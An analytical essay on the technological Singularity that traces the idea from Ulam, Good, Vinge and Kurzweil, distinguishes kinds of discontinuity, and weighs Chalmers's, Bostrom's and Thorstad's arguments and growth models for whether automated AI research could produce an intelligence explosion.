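# The Singularity as a Discontinuous Transition, and Whether It Is Taken Seriously

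## What would make the Singularity a discontinuity?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier trends no longer predict events. Most discussion of it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though some early theorists thought that computer networks, brain implants or biology might produce such intelligence first. Steam power, electricity and the computer each changed a great deal, but people designed them, so the speed of human thought limited the pace of development. If machines take over the designing, that limit no longer applies, and people disagree about what would then happen to the pace of change.

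Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ over which people and which tasks, so two forecasts of AGI may be about different things. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers call a short takeoff "fast" and a long one "slow".

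Supporters and critics both describe the Singularity as a discontinuity, a break in the trend of progress, but they don't always mean the same kind of break. The confusion comes from the history of the word.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered this subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, although later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, and it mentions neither computers nor intelligence. Both men were mathematicians, and in complex analysis an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any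 value, finite or infinite. Ulam does not say whether he had this technical sense in mind, but it suits a breakdown of forecasting better than a curve shooting upwards.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the discontinuity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He claimed that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

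Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, combined Ulam's term with the cause Good had proposed. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the January 1983 page of *Omni* magazine where he first used the term in its present sense. He made a fuller statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) claimed that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that this would be a point "where our old models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several possible routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, computer interfaces so close that their users could be considered superhuman,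 and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the Singularity. He read von Neumann's remark as being about ordinary progress, which he expected would bring only a glut of riches that society would never properly absorb. He drew some of his evidence from fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology with care and had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations ran into the unknowable quite soon.

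Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the idea into a forecast with graphs. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he claimed that technological change is exponential because each stage of technology helps to build the next, and that before the middle of this century the curve will be so steep that it looks vertical. He called this the law of accelerating returns. His main estimate is that the rate of "paradigm shift", at which one basic technical approach replaces another, doubles every decade. By this estimate, the whole twentieth century held only about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will hold about 20,000 years of it.

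The sum is about right if the premise is true, because a rate that starts at one and doubles every decade for a century adds up to roughly 14,800. The premise is harder to check. Kurzweil's charts plot milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and show the gaps between them shrinking. But people recall recent milestones more easily than ancient ones, so anybody's list is likely to include more recent ones. Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists from different sources show the same slope, but they would also do so if all their compilers shared this bias.

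### Three schools

By 2007, people used "the Singularity" to mean Vinge's limit on predicting the future, Kurzweil's accelerating technological change or Good's intelligence explosion, often mixing these meanings in one conversation. That year, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

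The core claim of Kurzweil's school of accelerating change is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The school's strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when future technologies, including AI, will be invented.

Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which light cannot escape from inside. Its core claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can foresee what such a mind will do without being at least as smart. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it does.

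The third school, the intelligence explosion, is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a chain reaction that has gone critical, and ability surges until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. His example is someone who predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would by then run at the speed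 of transistors and outpace the old curve.

The schools disagree about how machine intelligence affects the existing trend. Kurzweil thinks it keeps the trend going, because machines that redesign themselves will take over when humans can no longer think fast enough to sustain the acceleration. In the best-known book on the Singularity, he therefore writes that "from a mathematical perspective, there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the transition only looks like a break from our present, limited position. Yudkowsky thinks machine intelligence bends the trend upwards. Vinge thinks it makes the trend useless as a guide, and his essay, which gave the word "Singularity" its modern meaning, describes a break in our ability to foresee the future without giving a formula for it.

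Vinge's strong claim seems to me too strong as Yudkowsky words it, and the chess example shows why.

It can be possible to predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. For example, someone who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still bet confidently that it will win. Kurzweil similarly finds it difficult, but not impossible, to see past the Singularity's horizon.

### Three curves

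Three imaginary quantities, each starting at 1, help distinguish the kinds of break. The first, an exponential, doubles every ten years. The second, a hyperbola, follows the formula 100/(100 − t), where t is years since the start. The third, a staircase, gains one unit a year, except in year 51, when it gains 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Staircase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
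| 50 | 32 | 2 | 51 |
| 51 | 34 | 2.04 | 151 |
| 75 | 181 | 4 | 175 |
| 87.5 | 431 | 8 | 187.5 |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 199 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 200 |

The staircase shows a jump in level. It rises by 100 years' worth of progress in year 51, then goes back to one unit a year. By year 100 the exponential, which never jumped, is five times as high. A large jump can therefore matter less in the long run than steady compounding.

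A change in growth rate is a different thing. The exponential's growth rate stays constant, at about 7 percent a year in both its first decade and its last. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" at which an exponential turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on how the graph is drawn. Stretching the vertical axis moves it to an earlier year, and a logarithmic axis turns the curve into a straight line. The hyperbola's growth rate does rise, from 1 percent a year at the start to 2 percent at year 50 and 4 percent at year 75, because the rate at any moment is the current level divided by 100. Theories of self-improving AI try to establish a feedback of this sort, in which a higher level produces a higher growth rate. A growth rate can also change suddenly, as when something that doubled every ten years starts to double every year, but this puts a corner in the curve rather than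 a gap.

The hyperbola also becomes infinite at a finite date. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on, each half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100, when the formula has no value. No physical quantity can do this, so the formula must stop being true by that date, and it can't be used to predict what happens instead. Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which grows without limit in the same way as x approaches zero, but his own exponential is finite at every date.

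The infinity is also hard to anticipate. The hyperbola lies below the exponential for almost all of the century and overtakes it only about five weeks before the end. To an observer at year 50, the hyperbola would look the least dramatic of the three curves.

Finally, loss of predictability depends on what the forecaster knows, not on the shape of the curve. Kurzweil describes a lake owner whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish. Seven doublings were enough. The growth was smooth, but it surprised him because he did not know the rule. Conversely, someone who knew about year 51 could forecast the staircase exactly. Vinge expected the change to be fast, but he called it opaque because of the kind of mind involved. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very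 high speed for a thousand subjective years might never produce one human insight, and that superintelligence could stand to us as we stand to the dog.

### Measuring a jump

The jump in level is the easiest of these to measure. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, gives a definition in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. The group's example is a jump in the playing strength of chess programs in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of past progress.

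AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* then subtracts the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress in five years, which makes a 95-year discontinuity. The staircase has a 99-year discontinuity by the same rule, just short of the 100 years the group requires for a "large" one, though ten years is enough for "substantial". Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once scores zero, since it has only caught up with its trend.

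Calculating the figure takes a good deal of judgement. The same cotton gin could be a leap in cotton per worker but not in the cost of ginned cotton, so the result depends on the measure chosen. AI Impacts excludes the first appearance of anything, because going from zero scooters to one counts as infinitely many years of progress, which is not very informative.

The choice of trend matters even more for the Singularity. The hyperbola is a smooth curve that doubles from 50 to 100 between years 98 and 99. Measured against its average growth since year 0, that doubling is a discontinuity of about 16 years, which easily counts as "substantial". Measured against its growth in the previous year, the discontinuity is less than a year. When the growth rate changes abruptly, the size of the discontinuity also depends on how often the data are sampled. If a quantity that doubled every ten years begins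 to double every year, yearly data will show a discontinuity of nine years, too small for AI Impacts to report, while data taken every two years will show one of eighteen.

AI Impacts argues that the intelligence explosion Good described "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might find it hard to tell the two apart. Kurzweil's curve is not discontinuous either. A single year near 2100 would contain about a thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000, but it would be unremarkable compared with 2099. Anyone who calls the Singularity a discontinuity therefore needs to say which trend it would break, and over what interval.

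### Sudden and soon

How abrupt a change is doesn't depend on when it happens. If the staircase's jump came in year 500 instead of year 51, it would still be a jump of 100 units. Kurzweil and Vinge both expected the transition soon, but Kurzweil thought it would be smooth and Vinge thought it would be abrupt. Someone can consistently think that AGI is a century away and that takeoff, once it begins, will last a few weeks. Vinge wished he could regard these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, which would have changed their date but not their speed.

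The forum post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes a sharp jump relative to the previous curve from a steep rate of progress, and both from short clock time, meaning that the change takes little calendar time whatever the earlier trend was. How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, since a six-month takeoff could begin next year or in 2150. Trends in hardware, investment and test scores are evidence about when it will start, while its length depends more on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

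These distinctions matter because they affect how much warning people get. The post suggests that people would notice a jump, though perhaps too late to act. If progress were continuous but very fast, the world would become visibly strange, which would itself be a warning. If change were continuous, slow and spread over a long time, which sounds safest, people might get used to each step and fail to see how far AI had come. But slow progress would also provide capable AI systems, short of AGI, that could help with safety research before more dangerous ones arrived.

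The lack of upheaval today is also weaker evidence against a coming singularity than it seems. Ten years before its formula breaks down, the hyperbola is growing by 10 percent a year, a rate that some national economies have reached without anyone taking it as a sign of a singularity.

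## Why might self-improving AI cause an intelligence explosion?

A hyperbola describes growth that speeds itself up but doesn't explain why intelligence would grow that way. The usual explanation is still the one I. J. Good published in the 1960s, which is only a few lines long, and most of the later debate is about what it leaves out.

### Good's argument

Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one better than any person at every intellectual activity, to set off an intelligence explosion because designing machines is one of those activities. He also expected little delay between a machine of ordinary human intelligence and an ultraintelligent one. He thought that engineers who could build the first could probably build the second for twice the money.

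His definition compares the machine with people, but an explosion depends on how each machine compares with the next. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies that comparison in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine, A, that is a better designer than they are, A can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. People designed A, so A can design a machine, B, that is more intelligent than A itself. B designs C in the same way, and so on.

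The step from B to C assumes that B is a better designer than A as well as more intelligent, which Good's definition doesn't guarantee. Even an endless series of better machines need not amount to an explosion. If A scores 1 on some scale of intelligence, B 1.5, C 1.75 and D 1.875, and the gap keeps halving, every machine designs a better one but none reaches 2.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is defined as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The wording is almost the same as Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and human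 brains can only learn so much. Good's argument therefore can't succeed by its form alone, but relies on AI design differing from teaching in this respect.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

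1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

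For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to do it much faster. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who considers it must come from a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that took enormous luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this objection, and Chalmers agreed to rely mainly on the brain simulation argument. Others object that a simulated brain would have no real mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

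The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation would be no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Brain simulation is the method that best supports the first premise, but it does little to support the second. Chalmers replies that simulated brains running on fast hardware would help to find an extendible method. The weakness in the argument matters less if AI comes from machine learning, the method developers are using.

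Neither of these premises implies a break in the trend. A machine slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person could arrive through steady progress and go on improving steadily. Only the third premise implies a discontinuity, and only because it includes the words "soon after". The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same result. Chalmers replied that a gain of three IQ points per decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for AI+ but not for AI++. Hanson's objection would hold if the argument had no time limit.

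### The proportionality thesis

To support the third premise, Chalmers imagines a series of systems, each of which creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 10 percent and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach AI++. The steps don't shrink because Chalmers assumes the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument.

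If the thesis fails, the series can stall. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then to 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the series continued forever, the total gain would be about 21 percent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking steps reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out shrinking steps, which is true, but it leaves open whether systems that fit the definitions will ever exist. He accepts that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the thesis, and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

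He argues for it only briefly. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. He also thinks that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, and gives the example of Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, compared with an average person.

But Chalmers also makes the thesis easier to defend by requiring it to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for the number of generations it takes to reach superintelligence. The thesis can also be about any ability that, as it increases, makes a system better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming is an obvious candidate. The thesis therefore doesn't depend on "intelligence" being a single measurable thing, which many researchers doubt it is. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the extent that other abilities,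 such as doing science or waging war, rise with it. Chalmers suspects that enough of them would, but he treats this as an open question.

Chalmers's many defeaters include a war that halts technological progress and shortages of energy or money. People might also decide against building AI+, governments might ban it, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors was not in their interest. Chalmers considers this lack of motivation the most likely defeater. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff doubted that their government would try to prevent AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Because scarce resources count as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if a shortage of chips or electricity prevented AI++ from ever appearing.

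### The speed explosion

Chalmers supports "soon after" with a separate argument about computing speed, which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a shorter 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AI systems as capable as people do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers think twice as fast. After the first doubling, the next one still takes them two years of subjective time, but only one calendar year.

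| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Calendar time needed | Total time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 3.996 years |

The intervals of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on add up to four years. This is the same kind of hyperbola as before, with a limit of four years instead of a hundred.

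The sum depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thinking. If each takes 50 percent more than the one before, the calendar intervals still shrink, from two years to 1.5 and then 1.125, and the total comes to eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

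The sum also assumes that everything speeds up together, but faster thinking does not get a factory built any sooner. If a tenth of the original two years, or about ten weeks, goes on building and testing that can't be sped up, then every doubling takes at least that long and speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. The first ten doublings still take only about 5.6 years, and speed then doubles roughly every ten weeks. People could reasonably call this an explosion, even though the fixed delay prevents a mathematical singularity.

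Physical limits would also end the process at some point. Chalmers accepts this but sees no reason to think that human processing is anywhere near those limits.

Because thinking faster is not the same as thinking better, Chalmers combines gains in speed and intelligence. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, he observes, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But intelligence then grows much more slowly than speed. After ten generations, the machines are a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The 49th generation, the first to be a hundred times as intelligent, would have to come from two subjective years of work done in about a fifth of a microsecond, during which light travels less than 70 metres. So either the steps in intelligence must be much larger than 10 percent, or speed must account for most of the machines'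 advantage over us. Chalmers thinks it could. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and says that it would be many levels beyond us.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his version, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

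How intelligence grows depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change. If both stay constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does the work of improving itself, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent finds each further unit half as hard to gain, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

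Bostrom expects optimization power to jump at what he calls the crossover, when the system begins to contribute most of the effort that improves it. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter, uses Google to show how far an ordinary technology is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, the same 10 percent gain would make the employees almost 10 percent more productive, and the feedback would begin to matter.

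The ratio is true by definition, so it can't be evidence for an explosion. Bostrom gives separate reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as a human-level AI's ability to quickly read the whole internet. A commenter on the reading guide doubted that this gain would still be available, because developers would already have used it to reach human level. That was a good objection, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text long before anyone claimed that the models matched people at most tasks. According to the guide, the biggest gap in Bostrom's case comes before the crossover, where he needs either explosive growth driven by human effort or a crossover that is already close.

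### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most detailed philosophical attack on both versions. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind.

Thorstad considers sustained hyperbolic growth extraordinary, so he gives it a low prior probability and asks for strong evidence. He notes that world population grew hyperbolically for part of the twentieth century, and that a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The example shows that rapid growth can stop, but not that it will stop before it matters. A low prior is also easier to defend for growth curves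 in general than for AI research, because no earlier technology could take over the work of inventing its successor.

Another objection is that ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines will not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

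Thorstad is right that the difficulty rises, but an explosion depends on how quickly it rises. An eighteenfold increase over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. In the speed explosion, progress still accelerates as long as that figure is below 100 percent. If faster thinking could replace every part of the research effort, the increase in difficulty in Thorstad's own example would delay the four-year limit by only about eight months.

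Bottlenecks are a serious problem because faster thinking could not replace every part of research. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects delays from mining, building factories and generating power, and says that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole cycle of self-improvement. But even with a bottleneck, research may still become much faster than it is now. At ten times the present speed, twenty years of progress would take two years.

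Thorstad also worries about physical limits. Pushing more energy through a chip can overheat it, new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These problems all concern one way of improving computers, but Thorstad argues that any other way will eventually meet its own limits. Those limits could still be distant, and one that is ten doublings away would allow a thousandfold increase.

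Finally, Thorstad objects that more computing power may not bring proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a finding by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

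This evidence depends on the choice of scale. Strength in chess and Go is measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. Neither Elo points nor odds measure how much faster a better system would improve AI. Thorstad can fairly ask his opponents to name a measure that does, but he can't establish that growth is slow through his choice of scale.

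### Do his replies succeed?

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is mostly about the example of Turing. Thorstad argues that a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained to be made, cannot show that improvements will stay proportionate through many rounds. Turing also had more intelligent contemporaries who did not design computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. These objections to the example are convincing. They leave the proportionality thesis with little support but don't refute it, and they don't address the weaker version, which has to hold only for one type of system and a limited number of steps.

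Thorstad argues that several of the improvements Bostrom proposes are plausible but too small to cause an explosion, and that others, such as a single brilliant software insight, merely restate the hope of one. He mainly objects to Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom supposes that capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort. Each doubling would then add twice as many units as the last for the same work, so recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, would halve each time. Thorstad replies that effort actually rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance increased.

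That conclusion holds only for percentage gains, whereas Bostrom's ratio uses absolute gains. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold, so each unit of effort added about 165,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the beginning. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell steeply, though not quite as steeply as he assumed. Thorstad's reply must therefore depend on his other point, that transistors are not intelligence.

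### Answers to Thorstad

One commenter on a summary of Thorstad's paper, posted by Riley Harris on the Effective Altruism Forum, answered Thorstad by citing work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) showing that hyperbolic growth is possible even with strong diminishing returns. In standard economic models, new ideas raise output. If AI can do most jobs, some of that output can pay for more AI workers, who then find more ideas. The number of researchers can grow fast enough to outweigh the fact that discoveries keep getting harder.

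A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but listed them as one reason among five, and that he was writing about machine intelligence, not economic output. The same commenter noted that steady growth of 10 percent a year is fast but not accelerating. That is true, but the economic models do predict a rising rate if their assumptions hold, which counters any claim that diminishing returns alone would prevent an explosion. Another commenter pointed out that an economic boom might not produce machines far more intelligent than people.

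Other commenters thought Thorstad overstated the importance of bottlenecks. Developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. One commenter asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play in chess and Go. This may be because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately. Much scientific and engineering research cannot be simulated this way, so the board games are weak evidence about how easily such research could avoid delays.

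The same commenter argued that humans must be close to the stupidest possible beings that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, intelligence far greater than ours is possible, which supports Chalmers's second premise, but we can't infer from this how quickly any system would reach it.

### What can be measured

Some steps in these arguments are true by definition or follow from mathematics, so no experiment could count against them. Others depend on measurable facts about AI research, and at least one depends on what people choose to do.

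| Step in the argument | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | Definition |
| Growth equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance | Definition |
| Enough steps of equal ratio will pass any level | Mathematics |
| The method that produces AI can also produce AI+ | Results of further training and redesign |
| Difficulty rises more slowly than research ability | Research effort needed for each successive doubling |
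| Faster thinking speeds up the whole of research | Share of research time spent on experiments, manufacturing and waiting |
| AI does most of the work of improving AI | Share of that work done without people |
| The process stops far above human level | Physical limits, which are only partly known |
| Nobody prevents it | Political and commercial decisions |

Argument alone cannot settle whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Good's reasoning shows that a feedback loop is possible, but Thorstad's shows that such a loop can be too weak to cause an explosion. Among the measurable quantities, the timing depends most on how quickly research gets harder and how much of it cannot be sped up. Researchers can begin to estimate both from current AI development without first agreeing on a unit of intelligence.

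## How strong must the feedback be, and how strong is it now?

Economists have a standard model of how quickly research gets harder, which Charles Jones published in 1995. It explains why a country can keep hiring researchers without growing any faster. People who study AI takeoff have since adapted it to software, which can now do some of the research itself. The adapted model gives an exact threshold at which the feedback makes progress accelerate.

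### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. A doubles when developers can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power, or "compute". Let R be research effort. The model assumes that

growth rate of A = Rᵃ / Aᵇ

The exponent a describes how much extra research effort speeds up the growth of A. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make A grow twice as fast. It is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. At 0.5, twice as many researchers make A grow 41 percent faster. The exponent b describes how quickly the remaining problems get harder as A rises. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

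If the team stays the same size, the growth rate of A therefore falls. With b at 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. The team has to keep growing to hold that percentage steady.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2ᵃ, and the harder problems divide it by 2ᵇ. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r = a/b, which is roughly the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

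The following figures assume that b is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Months needed for | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6th doubling | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 11th doubling | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| First two doublings together | 22.4 | 24 | 25.8 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| First twenty together | 87 | 240 | 1,211 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The intervals add up to about 93 months, at which point the formula diverges, so this is another hyperbola. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. Progress slows, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in twenty years.

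It is also hard to tell early on which side of the threshold r is on. After two doublings, the accelerating case is little more than three months ahead of the slowing one, a gap much smaller than the noise in real data. How sharply progress accelerates depends on b as well as r. With an r of 1.2 and a b of 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the one before, and the formula diverges after 15 years instead of eight.

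No real system could follow the r = 1.2 column to its end. By the 44th doubling, A would be doubling in less than a day, and software would be about nine trillion times as efficient as at the start. There is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that how long the feedback stays strong depends on how far current systems are from that limit.

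A fixed delay also rules out infinite growth, as it did in the speed explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets the stricter condition that the "generation time" (how long one trip around the feedback loop takes) must rapidly approach zero. Large training runs take weeks or months, and adding researchers doesn't help when the steps of a project have to happen in order. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI that this could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

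Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever diverging. Suppose each generation of a system takes a year, and its capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and so on. After five years it is 32,768 times as capable as at the start, and its capability is finite at every later date. For anyone living through those five years, it would make little practical difference that capability never becomes infinite.

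### Estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder. They found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. The eighteenfold rise in the effort behind Moore's law that Thorstad cites is one of their results.

In the model's terms, their work shows that b is above zero, but it does not show that r is below 1. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5 on that measure. No explosion followed, because chips were not doing the research and companies had to hire the extra researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that people can also outpace the rising difficulty by working in parallel and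 sharing their results.

Software behaves like other industries when people do the research. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the evidence with eight other economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The review cites studies by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which estimate that past software progress would not have sustained itself without AI contributing to the research. If AI did the research, the outcome would depend on r.

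In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability in their estimates lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is at least hard to rule out, but they spend much of the article explaining why their data are poor.

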